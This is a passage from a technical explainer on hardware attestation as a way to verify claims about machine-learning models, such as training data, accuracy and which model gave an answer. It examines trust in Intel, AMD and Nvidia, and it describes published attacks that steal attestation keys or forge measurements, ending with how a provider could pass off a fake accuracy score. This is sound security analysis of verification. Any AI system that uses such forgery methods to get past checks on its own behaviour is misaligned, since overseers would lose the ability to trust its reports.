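| 7. Dataset certificate | A certifier that the bank accepts has signed h(D_te) | Dataset certifier | The score is correct, but the test set is unsuitable |

The bank also relies on the company, as operator, not to attack the processor physically. No step in the procedure tests this.

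Software from Intel handles much of the first two steps, but Intel warns that trusting a quote is different from trusting the enclave. In an Intel demonstration, the sample program reports that verification "completed successfully" for a quote from an enclave in debug mode. The owner of the machine can read and change such an enclave's memory, so the quote is worthless as evidence about a model. The bank must itself check the quote to see whether the debug marker is off and whether it recognises the enclave and its signer.

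Missing patches only produce a warning. The quote still counts as valid, and Intel lets the verifier decide whether to accept it, since a given weakness may not matter for every kind of work. A bank has good reason to be strict, because the company owns the machine and could leave it unpatched on purpose.

The certificates, revocation lists and patch data come from Intel's provisioning service, and data centres usually keep a local copy. Intel signs them, so a company running the local copy cannot forge them. The company could still serve an outdated version, so the bank should check the dates or fetch the data from Intel.

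Laminator's attestation formats do not include a challenge, so the bank cannot carry out the freshness step as the table describes. This does little harm to the claim in this example, because if the company replays an old quote for the same applicant, it is still true that this model once gave this answer to this record. A challenge is necessary when the claim is about the model the company is running today.

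In PAL\*M, the initiator that requests the run also chooses the timestamp, so the verifier has to trust the initiator to date the run correctly. An initiator colluding with the prover could put last year's date on today's run. Birkholz and colleagues describe another option, where a distributor regularly sends out identifiers that many machines and verifiers can use at the same time. That would suit a quote with many readers, but all of them would depend on the distributor.

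A small bank may not want to run these checks itself. In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues, a verifier can sign its conclusion and pass it on, and the recipient needs a trust relationship only with that verifier. If a regulator acted as the verifier, the bank could check just the regulator's signature. The regulator would still depend on every party in the table, so the bank would depend on those parties indirectly, as well as on the regulator.

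### What happens when a link is missing

The company's claim joins several statements with "and", so it fails if any of them fails:

- Without the distribution attestation, the bank knows which file the company trained on but not its sex ratio.
- Without the proof of training, the company could have measured the ratio in a file that it never used for training.
- Without the accuracy attestation, the model might do no better than a coin toss.
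- Without the input-model-output attestation, the answer could have come from a cheaper model.
- Without the dataset certificate, the company could have tested the model on a few hundred easy records.
- Without the program certificate, the figures could come from a script that always prints 81.09%.

The four attestations can also fail together, because they all depend on Intel's key. If the company extracts an attestation key from one genuine processor, it can forge all four quotes and copy the certified dataset hash into them. The certificates would still be genuine, and every comparison in the table would succeed. By contrast, a careless dataset certifier undermines only the accuracy score. In his talk *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, Duddu explicitly assumes that attestation keys do not leak.

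### What the attestations cost

Duddu and colleagues timed each kind of attestation on an Intel server. The baseline is the same job run in an enclave without hashing or attestation, and the last column covers all the models and datasets they tested.

| Operation | Baseline, Census data | Added time | Increase | Increase in all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 10.01 s | 36 ms | 0.36% | 0.36% to 2.05% |
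| Training, larger model | 11.53 s | 24 ms | 0.21% | At most 0.32% |
| Accuracy, larger model | 10.48 s | 33 ms | 0.31% | At most 0.35% |
| Single answer, larger model | 7.87 ms | 29 ms | 369% | About 40% to 3,955% |

Producing a quote takes roughly 17 to 32 milliseconds whatever the job. This is negligible for a training run, which took 59 hours for one of the film-review models. The low figure for the distribution attestation depends on counting preprocessing as part of the job. Preprocessing took 9.9 of the 10 seconds, while computing the sex ratio took 4 milliseconds, much less time than signing the result.

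For a single answer, generating the quote takes longer than running the model. A bank officer would not notice a delay of 29 milliseconds, but a company that answers thousands of requests per second would need far more processors. The company could reduce this load by using one quote to attest a batch of answers for the same client.

### Signing answers with a software key

Duddu and colleagues also tested a cheaper way to attest each answer:

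1. When the inference enclave starts, it generates a key pair. The private key stays in the enclave's memory.
2. The enclave gets one quote from the hardware that covers the public key.
3. For each answer, the enclave signs h(M), h(I) and h(O) with the private key, using ordinary software.
4. The bank checks the quote once, and after that it only checks the ordinary signatures.

The paper's table lists this method's overhead as 0.17 to 1.17 under a percent heading, but those numbers are ratios. The times in the same table give an overhead of about 17% to 117%. Duddu's talk and Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* also give the range as 0.17% to 1.17%. The percentages below are calculated from the times.

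| Model | Answer alone | Added with a hardware quote | Added with a software signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, smaller | 0.75 ms | 29.7 ms (3,955%) | 0.9 ms (117%) |
| Census, larger | 7.9 ms | 29.0 ms (369%) | 6.6 ms (83%) |
| Faces, smaller | 229 ms | 91 ms (40%) | 68 ms (30%) |
| Faces, larger | 352 ms | 127 ms (36%) | 102 ms (29%) |
| Film reviews, smaller | 54 ms | 30 ms (55%) | 11 ms (20%) |
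| Film reviews, larger | 101 ms | 44 ms (44%) | 17 ms (17%) |

The software key is still a clear improvement, though not a hundredfold one. Most of the remaining overhead for the face models comes from hashing the model file, which the test repeated for every answer. A real service could load and hash the model once and keep it in protected memory, so its overhead might be quite different.

The method also changes what the verifier must trust. In Laminator's adversary model, leaks of enclave data do not harm the verifier, but the software key is data in the enclave's memory. If the company can read the key through a side channel, it can sign any answer. The bank therefore depends on the people who wrote the program and the signing library to have protected the key.

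*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, uses the same pattern. It defines a standard receipt for one answer, with hashes of the model, the request, the response and the platform's attestation document. Signing data the size of a receipt took about 32 microseconds on an ordinary cloud server, while software signing in Laminator took up to 4.8 milliseconds, so it seems the method could be made faster.

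Anyone with the public key can check such a receipt using common software. But the receipt contains only a hash of the attestation document, and the draft does not define how the signing key relates to the TEE. It recommends generating the key inside the TEE and including the public key in the attestation document. A bank that checks just the receipt's signature learns only that somebody holds the key, so it must also obtain and verify the attestation document.

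Tsyrulnikov points out two further weaknesses. On Amazon's Nitro platform, the enclave takes the time from the host, so the host's owner controls the date on the receipt. Hashes give little privacy when there are few possible answers. The Census model can give only two, so anyone who sees a hash of the answer alone can hash both possibilities and learn which one the applicant got.

### What PAL\*M adds for language models

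A language model goes through more stages than the Census model before it answers a customer. A company may take a published model, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset), quantize it (store its weights with fewer bits to save memory) and deploy it as a chatbot. Every change to the weights changes the model's hash, h(M), which breaks the chain of attestations unless another attestation connects the old hash to the new one.

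Chantasantitam and colleagues define an attestation for changes to a model. It contains the hashes of the model before and after the change, the type of change, the settings and any dataset used. It also includes a hash of the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers for the model, because a different tokenizer would give the same model different input. If the operation used the graphics processor, the attestation includes that processor's own attestation token.

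These attestations link one version of a model to another, but a test score for the first may not hold for the second. Suppose a company tests the full model and then serves a quantized version. The attestations show that the served version came from the tested model, but quantization may have made it worse. A careful verifier would ask for a test of the quantized version itself.

For chat sessions, the model's response depends on everything earlier in the conversation. If q is the new question, r the response and H the session's history, the claim is that

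r = M(M_tok(earlier part of H, followed by q))

where M_tok is the tokenizer. The confidential VM signs the hashes of q, r, H, M and M_tok.

Asokan's talk identifies two other places where hashes in the chain may not match. A company usually preprocesses its training text and saves the result as a new file, so the hash in the distribution attestation no longer matches the one in the proof of training. A preprocessing attestation links the two files. The bank may also have to match the certifier's ordinary hash to a multiset hash from the training run, which requires a binding attestation. Binding one hundredth of BookCorpus took 337.5 seconds, so the whole collection would take over nine hours at that rate, though the company would only have to do it once.

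PAL\*M's reported overhead is under 11% for common operations, including training, fine-tuning, quantization, testing and chat sessions. Two results for Llama-3.1-8B are slightly higher, at 11.2% of total running time for the MMLU exam questions and 11.4% for a chat session. Both are about 13% of the baseline running time. Fine-tuning had much lower overhead, at most 2.3% of total running time for any of the three models tested.

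The added time is again proportionally largest for a single answer. Llama-3.1-8B took 14.5 seconds to answer one question without PAL\*M and 43.3 seconds with it, mainly because hashing the model took 27 seconds. A session of 50 questions also needed this hashing only once, and its total time rose from 227 to 256 seconds.

The longer chain also involves more parties. In the prototype, an Nvidia online service checks the graphics processor's token, so the verifier depends on Nvidia's service as well as its hardware. According to the paper, the verifier should get reference values for the VM image, the TDX module and the graphics processor from Intel and Nvidia. Intel can supply the value for its own module, but it has no reason to know the hash of an image that contains somebody else's measuring programs, so another party has to vouch for that image.

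### What the Tamarin proof assumes and covers

The formal proof of PAL\*M in Tamarin covers the protocol's messages. According to Tamarin Prover's *Cryptographic Messages*, the tool represents messages as symbolic terms instead of strings of bits, and uses equations to describe what the cryptography can do. Chantasantitam and colleagues represent the machine-learning job the same way, as runOp(op, I), meaning "the result of operation op on inputs I". The proof doesn't examine how the operation computes that result, so it would still hold if the accuracy script counted wrongly.

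The six goals are as follows:

| Goal | What the researchers prove in the model |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | The adversary never learns the signing keys or any output marked private |
| VM image | The host installed the image named in the quote before the verifier accepted it |
| Authenticity | The quoting enclave signed every accepted quote |
| Report integrity | The quoting enclave checked the processor's report for tampering before signing |
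| Output | The reported output is the result of the operation on the stated inputs |
| Input | The VM had loaded the stated inputs into protected memory |

The goal for the VM image does not establish that the image is good, so the verifier still needs a reference value to check that. The model also treats the VM and the graphics processor as one trusted unit, so it does not cover the case where the host reassigns the graphics processor.

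The authenticity result adds little evidence that the signatures would stop a forger, because it follows from how one rule in the Tamarin model is written. A Tamarin model consists of rules that use up and create "facts". The rule by which the verifier accepts a quote needs a fact that only the quoting enclave's rule can create, so the verifier in the model cannot accept a forged quote even if the adversary has the signing key.

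None of the six goals covers freshness. In the model, the challenge arrives over a network that the adversary controls, and the verifier never picks a challenge or compares the one it receives with the one it expected. The argument that PAL\*M detects replayed quotes appears sound, but it is informal, and the model does not check it.

For data on disk, the model assumes that two runs with the same multiset of records read them in the same order. This holds in the model because its program always requests records 1, 2, 3 and so on. Real training shuffles the records, and two shuffles can give the same multiset hash but different trained models. For shuffled data, the verifier relies on the proof by hand, which shows which records the program used but not their order.

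## What does the manufacturer's key vouch for?

All four of the credit-scoring company's quotes trace back to Intel's root key through a chain of certificates, though the root key never signs a quote itself. It signs a certificate for another key, which certifies the next, and so on down to a key inside the company's own machine that signs the quote.

### From a quote to Intel's root certificate

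During manufacture, Intel burns two secret keys into the fuses of each SGX processor. The root seal key protects data that enclaves store on disk. Intel states that it generates this key at random and then removes all traces of it from its systems. The root provisioning key supports attestation. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, part of the manual for a product that analyses confidential data in enclaves, notes that Intel keeps a copy of every processor's root provisioning key.

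An SGX quote comes about in these steps:

1. Intel's quoting enclave checks the processor's report and signs its contents with an attestation key. This gives the quote.
2. Another Intel program on the machine, the provisioning certification enclave, confirms that the attestation key belongs to a genuine quoting enclave. It signs this statement with the provisioning certification key (PCK).
3. Intel certifies the public half of the PCK with an intermediate key.
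4. Intel's root key certifies the intermediate key.

The verifier stores the root certificate and checks the signatures in the opposite order. The processor computes the PCK as

PCK = KDF(root provisioning key, identity of the enclave's signer, patch versions)

where KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a secret and some other inputs into a new key. If the company wrote its own enclave and asked for the PCK, the processor would return a different key, because Intel did not sign that enclave. No Intel certificate covers the different key.

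The patch versions are in the formula so that the company can't pretend to have installed an update. Each security update gives the machine a new PCK with a new certificate, and a processor running old microcode (its updatable internal code) can't access the keys for later versions.

TDX uses the same chain, with its own quoting enclave. The TDX report covers the confidential VM and the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the VM from the host.

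A server with several processors must register with Intel before it can attest. When it first starts, its processors generate shared platform keys, which replace the single chip's provisioning key in the formula. The server sends these keys, encrypted, to Intel's registration service, which checks that every processor is genuine and that none is on Intel's revocation list. If the server fails, Intel issues no certificate for it, so it can still run enclaves but cannot attest.

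### AMD's and Nvidia's keys

On AMD's chips, a small security processor, rather than a quoting enclave, signs the attestation report with a versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). According to *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, a talk by AMD engineer Powell (2022), this key is derived from a secret unique to the chip and from the versions of the boot loader, the security processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. An AMD root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the VCEK. Each product line has its own root key, according to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025). Root certificates last 25 years and VCEK certificates last seven.

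A verifier can misread the patch level in an AMD report. The hypervisor may have the chip report an older version than it is running, to give customers time to prepare for an update. Powell therefore tells verifiers to use the "committed" version, the oldest that the machine can still go back to, when checking for the fixes they care about.

AMD also supplies cloud providers with an alternative signing key. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes this key as unique to a provider and a patch level. Many chips can share it, so the signature alone identifies the provider but not the machine.

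Nvidia's H100 has a device key that Nvidia certifies. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Athens security firm CENSUS, examines H100s attached to TDX machines on Google Cloud. The H100 signs hashes of its firmware and the state of its fuses. The signature doesn't cover the driver, which is the software in the confidential VM that sets up and controls the H100.

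### What a valid chain proves

If every signature is valid, the bank knows that a genuine Intel processor, of a known model and at a known patch level, reported a certain measurement and certain user data. Intel says that TDX attestation assures a remote party that a VM has TDX's hardware isolation and that the trusted components are up to date "or at an expected level". The verifier has to decide which level to expect.

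This conclusion assumes that only the processor had the attestation key. The next section deals with cases in which attackers had such a key.

A genuine signature does not show that the measuring program is any good. An SGX certificate also does not name the machine's owner or location. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists other dangers that its confidential-computing design does not cover, including a malicious VM image from the model provider, vulnerable code inside the VM, side channels and physical attack. The malicious image is close to the case here, where the model provider is the party with a reason to cheat.

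### Why a GPU job depends on two manufacturers

The Census model is small enough to run in an enclave on an Intel processor. Large language models need graphics processors, which are separate devices with their own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to protect data on such a device when it has its own TEE:

- The accelerator alone decrypts the data and does all the processing. The host only passes encrypted data along and needs no TEE.
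- A program on the main processor prepares the data and passes it to the accelerator over an encrypted connection. That program sees the data in the clear, so it needs a TEE too.

PAL\*M works in the second way. Its program runs in an Intel confidential VM and sends work to an Nvidia H100. Intel's signature covers the program, and Nvidia's covers the H100, which does most of the arithmetic. A stolen Nvidia key would therefore be as useful to the prover as a stolen Intel key, because the prover could pass off its own device as an H100 and return whatever numbers it liked.

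The verifier also needs to know that both pieces of evidence concern the same job. Chantasantitam and colleagues include the graphics processor's token in the measurements that determine the quote's user data, so the prover can't later swap in another token without changing the hash.

CENSUS tied the evidence together through an encrypted connection:

1. The client sends a nonce. The program in the VM generates a key pair and a certificate for it.
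2. The quote's user data contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks the quote, then opens a connection and checks that the other end uses that certificate.
4. Over this connection, the program sends the evidence from the graphics processor.

In step 4 the program in the VM chooses the nonce for the graphics processor, so the client relies on that program to ensure that Nvidia's evidence is fresh. In both designs, software inside the VM joins the two manufacturers' statements. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could tamper with the encrypted session between the VM and the graphics processor. Nvidia's signature would not reveal this, so the verifier must rely on the measurements on the Intel side, and on whoever vouches for the VM image, to establish the driver's integrity.

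### Patches, revocation and Intel's services

A processor can pass the bank's check one day and fail it the next without any change to the machine, because Intel has since disclosed a flaw. An Intel revision history shows that the company added attestation responses for three security advisories between March 2022 and February 2023. Intel publishes the current patch requirements as signed lists, which it calls TCB info.

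Until 2025, a verifier could not tell whether it had the latest list, because several versions were valid at once. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, explains how a host could exploit this. The versions used to be at most six weeks apart. After the security update of March 12, 2024, Intel kept an outdated list valid for up to six months, and for the update of November 12, 2024, it planned to allow twelve months. A host that supplied the old list could leave a publicly known weakness unpatched for a year while its quotes still counted as up to date.

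Beekman's employer, Fortanix, which sells confidential-computing products, raised the problem with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025 Intel began publishing signed numbers that show which list is newer. The verifier must compare the number in its list with the latest published numbers, because an old list can still have a valid signature and date.

Attesting to past training raises a problem that attesting to a live server doesn't. Suppose the company trains its model in January on a fully patched machine, and in June Intel discloses a flaw that was there all along. The January quote passes under the list from that month but fails under the June list. The company may have known about the flaw before Intel did, so a cautious bank would use the June list, even though the company had installed every available patch. The bank could then ask the company to repeat the training on a patched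 machine.

Verifiers also depend on Intel to keep its certificates and software working. The certificate for the key that signs the patch lists was due to expire on May 21, 2025. Kimura of the blockchain company Datachain, whose system rejects expired data, asked on Intel's forum whether a replacement was coming. A moderator replied that Intel had issued one that day. *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, a notice by Scott_R_Intel on the same forum, gives April 30, 2026 as the end date for two older versions of the interface through which verifiers fetch certificates. Intel also expects to stop updating the Windows versions of its attestation software, but not the Linux versions, by the end of 2026.

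The biggest change so far was the end of Intel's original SGX attestation service. The service used a signature scheme called EPID, which hid which machine had signed a quote. A verifier had to send each quote to Intel, which returned a signed verdict, and production use required a commercial licence. Newer processors use ordinary signatures (ECDSA), so a verifier can download Intel's certificates and lists, store them, and check quotes without contacting Intel each time. In 2022 Intel said it had dropped EPID from its newer server chips mainly because data-centre customers wanted more control and less reliance on Intel's infrastructure.

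Intel discontinued the EPID service on April 2, 2025, explaining that many of the products that used it were past their servicing lifetime. From that date, a machine that could produce only EPID quotes could no longer convince a new verifier, even if it worked as well as before. The newer method depends less on Intel keeping a service running, since a verifier can check quotes with stored certificates for a while. The verifier still needs fresh revocation and patch lists, which only Intel can sign.

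### Who appraises the quote

The manufacturer certifies the chip, but someone else can decide whether a quote is good enough. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* invites companies to build their own attestation services with its open-source software. Many verifiers will prefer to send the quote to an existing service, which checks it and returns a signed token containing its findings.

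| Service | Run by | What the verifier must add to its list of trusted parties |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel | An online service with its own signing key, though no new company if the processor is Intel's |
| Nvidia Remote Attestation Service | Nvidia | The same for Nvidia |
| Microsoft Azure Attestation | Microsoft | Microsoft, which is also the operator if the machine is in its cloud |
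| DigiCert's verification service | DigiCert, a company that issues certificates for websites | A further company, on top of the chip's manufacturer |

By default, Intel's Trust Authority issues a token whether or not the quote meets the customer's policies, and lists in the token which policies matched (Intel, 2025). A bank that checked only the token's signature could therefore accept a quote that had failed every policy the bank set. Since April 2024, customers have been able to ask Trust Authority to issue a token only if all the policies match.

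CENSUS adds that the client should compare the token with the original quote, because otherwise it trusts the online service in place of the hardware. While testing, CENSUS found a bug in Trust Authority, with no sign of malice, and reported it to Intel. Such a bug would not have affected a client using the manual method, in which the client fetches the certificates and lists and checks the quote itself.

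Intel presents Trust Authority as independent, and it is independent of the cloud provider that runs the machine. On Intel's product page, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft welcomes the choice of verifier it gives Azure customers. But Intel is judging its own product when the question is whether Intel's hardware deserves trust.

*From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a set of DigiCert slides by Trzupek, describes a scheme in which DigiCert checks evidence from medical devices that run AI models, while the device maker and the AI vendor supply the reference values. DigiCert does not make processors, but it can reject a quote that Intel's certificates support, for instance because a patch is missing. It can't detect a quote that Intel has forged, because its check also ends at Intel's root certificate. For devices already in hospitals, DigiCert takes the reference values from the device in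 a "known-good state", so someone has to vouch for the device's condition on that day. In the slides, DigiCert also offers a TEE that it manages, and if a customer bought both services, DigiCert would be appraising its own environment.

An appraiser, like a regulator that checks quotes for the bank, is one more party to trust. It can approve a bad quote by mistake, under pressure, or because an intruder has changed its policies. Nvidia says its design does not protect against a compromised attestation administrator. An appraiser may still be safer for a small bank, which could easily forget to check the debug marker if it wrote its own checking software.

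### The manufacturer as an adversary

Laminator and PAL\*M both assume the manufacturer is honest. A dishonest manufacturer could forge a quote without access to the company's machine.

Intel's pages document part of what this would take. For servers with several processors, Intel says it stores the platform's root keys and uses them to derive the public halves of the PCKs. Intel keeps the keys burned into single chips in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing keys) in a protected data centre, according to older SGX documentation cited in heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*. Heise adds that Intel no longer publishes documentation on the root provisioning key.

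Intel could very likely also obtain the private keys, though this is an inference. An ordinary ECDSA public key is computed from its private key, so anyone who derives the public key from a stored secret would normally compute the private key first. CENSUS reaches the same conclusion and warns that Intel could re-sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain, though it calls this unlikely.

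AMD's practice suggests the same. Its key service creates each VCEK certificate on request, even for a patch level that AMD has not yet released. No chip can have computed the key for that level yet, so AMD must be able to compute the public half itself. It presumably holds each chip's secret or a value it derived from that secret, but the specification does not explain the method.

A company that deleted its copies of these secrets could still forge quotes if it held the root key, because it could certify a new key for a processor that does not exist and sign any quote with it. The copies only add the ability to forge a quote in the name of a particular real machine. Nvidia could do the same for graphics processors.

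A manufacturer could also hide a weakness in the code that enforces the isolation. CENSUS rebuilt the TDX quoting enclave from Intel's source code and got the same measurement as Intel's signed version, so outsiders can check that program. It found no official way to do the same for the TDX module. The field that should identify the module's signer was also empty, which Intel said was normal when Intel is the signer. So as of April 2025, a verifier had to take Intel's word for the module's hash. CENSUS's findings are about what outsiders can verify, and it found no backdoor.

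The manufacturer might act under government orders. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the Trusted Platform Module, considers a state that compels a cloud provider to install compromised software, and concludes that a hash of software nobody can inspect would then mean little. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so by the same reasoning the US government could try to make one of them hand over a key or sign a false certificate. No such order has become public. The possibility hardly matters to a bank that checks a credit model, but it would matter a great deal to a foreign government that relied on attestations to monitor AI training in the United States.

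In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors for remote access or control. The dispute was about tracking and remote shutdown rather than forged attestations, but in both cases an outside verifier cannot inspect the whole chip and has to decide whether to believe the maker's denial.

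### The case for trusting manufacturers

A chip maker rarely has anything to gain from a false claim about somebody else's model. If Intel forged an accuracy score for the credit-scoring company, it would help one small customer and endanger a product it sells to every major cloud provider. The credit-scoring company gains directly from a better score, so the bank is better off trusting Intel than the company.

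Manufacturers also compete on security. Intel (2026) advertises in its annual security report that AMD disclosed 77% more flaws in its confidential-computing firmware than Intel did between 2023 and 2025. The figure is weak evidence about whose chips are safer, because a company that searches harder finds and reports more flaws. But Intel's decision to advertise it suggests that both firms expect customers to care about security.

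Outsiders also examine the products. Fortanix noticed the overlapping patch lists, and Intel changed its practice about seven months later. CENSUS could rebuild one of Intel's signing programs and publish its complaints about the rest. Such scrutiny is good at finding mistakes in published designs but much less likely to catch a deliberate forgery, because a quote that Intel forged would pass every check in the bank's procedure. A forgery therefore threatens Intel's reputation only if someone inside the company leaks it or someone compares the quote with other evidence about the model.

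The argument from interest is weaker when the manufacturer has a stake in the model. Nvidia, for example, publishes its own language models, and if its hardware attested to one of them, Nvidia would partly be vouching for itself. The Trusted Computing Group says that chip makers and cloud operators are less likely to collude when they are separate companies, but that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. A verifier should therefore check who owns the model and the machine before counting the manufacturer's signature as independent evidence.

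## How have quotes been forged despite the manufacturer's key?

A quote can be false even if Intel is honest, and academic researchers have forged quotes several times without the manufacturer's help. Some teams stole the signing key from a genuine machine, which let them sign any measurement they liked on any computer. Others made a genuine chip sign the measurement of software that was not running, without stealing the key. In both cases the certificates still lead back to Intel or AMD, so a bank that checks the credit-scoring company's quotes sees nothing wrong.

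### Stealing the signing key

Foreshadow, which Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published in August 2018, extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave using software alone. Intel's processors executed instructions before they had finished checking whether the program was allowed to read the data. This left traces of the data in the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, and an attacker who controlled the operating system could recover an enclave's secrets from those traces. Intel fixed the leak with microcode updates. Updated machines received new attestation keys, so a verifier could reject any machine still using an old one.

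More recent thefts exploit the way servers encrypt their memory. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules. SGX on PCs could protect up to 512 MB this way. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to protect as much as 1 TB on servers. This means the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the traffic can't decrypt it directly, but can see when a value repeats. If a calculation uses only a few possible values, the observer can work out which ciphertext stands for which value and so follow the calculation.

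WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed in September 2025 how to forge SGX quotes. The researchers put an interposer between the processor and a module of DDR4 memory, the older of the two types now common in servers. They needed physical access to the machine and control of its software, but they said the equipment was cheap and easy to buy online, according to The Hacker News (2025). SC Media reports that they extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully trusted.

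The team then used the stolen key against Crust, a blockchain network that pays its members to store files. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with the key and a modified enclave could fake the proofs of storage the network relies on. A dishonest model provider would similarly use an altered program to make a false claim under a genuine key.

In October 2025 a team with some of the same members published TEE.fail, which extended the method to DDR5, the newer type of memory. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for watching memory traffic from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted the provisioning certification key (PCK), which certifies a machine's attestation keys, from a 5th-generation Intel Xeon server. The server had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level, so even a bank that rejected every unpatched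 machine would have accepted it.

SGX and TDX both depend on the enclave that holds this key. The researchers used the PCK to certify their own attestation keys, which had never been inside a quoting enclave, and signed whatever SGX or TDX reports they wanted. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as platforms the research applies to.

The team also used the stolen Intel key to get around Nvidia's attestation. In tests of the confidential-VM software dstack, they could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran a programming notebook and a language-model chat interface without TEE protection, and both passed Nvidia's check.

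The same trick would probably work against PAL\*M, where only a hash in the Intel quote ties the graphics processor's token to the job. Anyone with an Intel key can put any hash in the quote, and so could use a token from any H100 that answers the challenge. The prover would not need an Nvidia key, so requiring signatures from two manufacturers adds little when one signature links the other to the job.

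Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's newest server chips. They recovered a confidential VM's own signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside the VM. AMD's attestation key belongs to the separate security processor, which has internal memory, so a device on the main memory bus is less likely to reach it. AMD's chips were still vulnerable to the attacks on measurements described below.

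### Making the chip sign a false measurement

Server memory encryption also doesn't guarantee freshness, meaning that the processor can tell that data decrypts properly but not that it is the latest version. Intel (2025) says Fortanix, the company that had complained about outdated patch lists, also reported a potential attack in which an interposer could replay old data.

An interposer that alters memory traffic can exploit this. Battering RAM, published in 2025, used a $50 device to redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controlled, according to The Hacker News (2025). It worked only with DDR4 memory, because DDR5's different command format blocks the redirection.

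*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result on DDR5 in September 2026. The attack uses an interposer that makes chosen writes to memory disappear, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding design work and assembly. An attacker who controls the machine's software needs one short visit to install the device and can do everything else remotely. The team has published the board designs and firmware, so a later attacker would not have to repeat the design work.

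On Intel TDX, the researchers used lost writes to gain access to memory that only the TDX module should control. They started a confidential VM, which could contain any backdoor, and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. The TDX module then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. DDRop also interferes with confidential VMs on AMD's chips, but the team forged attestations only on TDX.

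TDX has a default memory mode and a stronger optional one, called cryptographic integrity. In the default mode, the researchers could also switch another customer's VM into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, and copy its memory. The stronger mode prevents this because it detects tampering with data encrypted under another VM's key. It does not prevent the forged measurement, since the attacker tampers only with its own VM. The stronger mode therefore helps protect a cloud customer from a spying host, but not a bank from a credit-scoring company that forges its own VM's measurement.

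In November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich made public Mior, an attack that forges measurements on AMD's SEV-SNP without a memory interposer. AMD's chips keep a Reverse Map Table (RMP) in main memory that lists each memory page's owner and permitted kinds of access. The security processor fills in this table as the machine starts. The researchers diverted some of these writes to a graphics card they controlled. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table stayed blank, including the entry that protects the table itself (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026).

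The team carried out two tests on an EPYC 9135, a server processor of AMD's Zen 5 generation:

- In the debug test, they turned on debugging for a confidential VM that had it disabled, then read and changed the VM's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts.
- In the attestation test, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM. The malicious VM's attestation reports then described the harmless software.

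The success rate of 1,000 out of 1,000 applies only to the debug test. That test matters to a verifier too, because a company that can change a VM's memory can wait until the chip has measured the accuracy script and then alter the result. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding, an optional AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may be vulnerable but did not test them.

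*Mior* (2026) describes its attack as software-only. The attack belongs to XCA, the researchers' name for a family of attacks that misconfigure the connections inside AMD's chips. It requires control of the hypervisor, the BIOS (the machine's start-up firmware) and a plug-in PCIe device such as a graphics card. An outside hacker would find it hard to control all three, but a company that owns its server already does and need not buy anything.

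Four related attacks on SEV-SNP came out between October 2025 and August 2026, from teams that share members with Mior's:

- *RMPocalypse* exploited a gap in the protection of the RMP during start-up. Overwriting eight bytes was enough to compromise the whole table, and the researchers used this to forge attestation values, as *RMPocalypse* describes. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives its severity as 6.0 out of 10.
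- *Fabricked* misdirected the security processor's writes using altered start-up firmware. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, forged attestation reports and switched on debugging without physical access.
- *BreakFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BreakFAST*, sent the security processor's reads and writes to a different part of the chip's internal network.
- *Staleus* made the security processor work with outdated data. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) gives a success rate of 100% and says that the attacker needs only control of the hypervisor.

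SEV-SNP also relies on the processor's microcode. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, Google found in February 2025 that AMD used an insecure hash function when checking microcode signatures, so attackers could load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP.

The published flaws are weak evidence of whether Intel's chips are safer than AMD's. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study both manufacturers, but they studied AMD because it had published more documentation and source code, while Intel's checks on its internal connections are proprietary and undocumented.

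### What one forged quote does to a claim about a model

Suppose the credit-scoring company's model gets 81% of the test records right and the company wants to claim 95%. With a stolen PCK, it can write the false figure in a text file, hash the file and sign a quote that contains this hash, the measurement of the approved accuracy program, the bank's challenge and the hash of the certified test set. The quote then passes all seven of the bank's checks.

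The company doesn't have to run the accuracy program or any other program. If it promised the bank the large model but answers with a smaller one, it can sign the large model's hash together with the smaller model's answer.

A false measurement does the same damage. The company runs its own script, which always reports 95%, in a VM whose quote contains the measurement of the approved script. The hardware's signature on the script's report is genuine.

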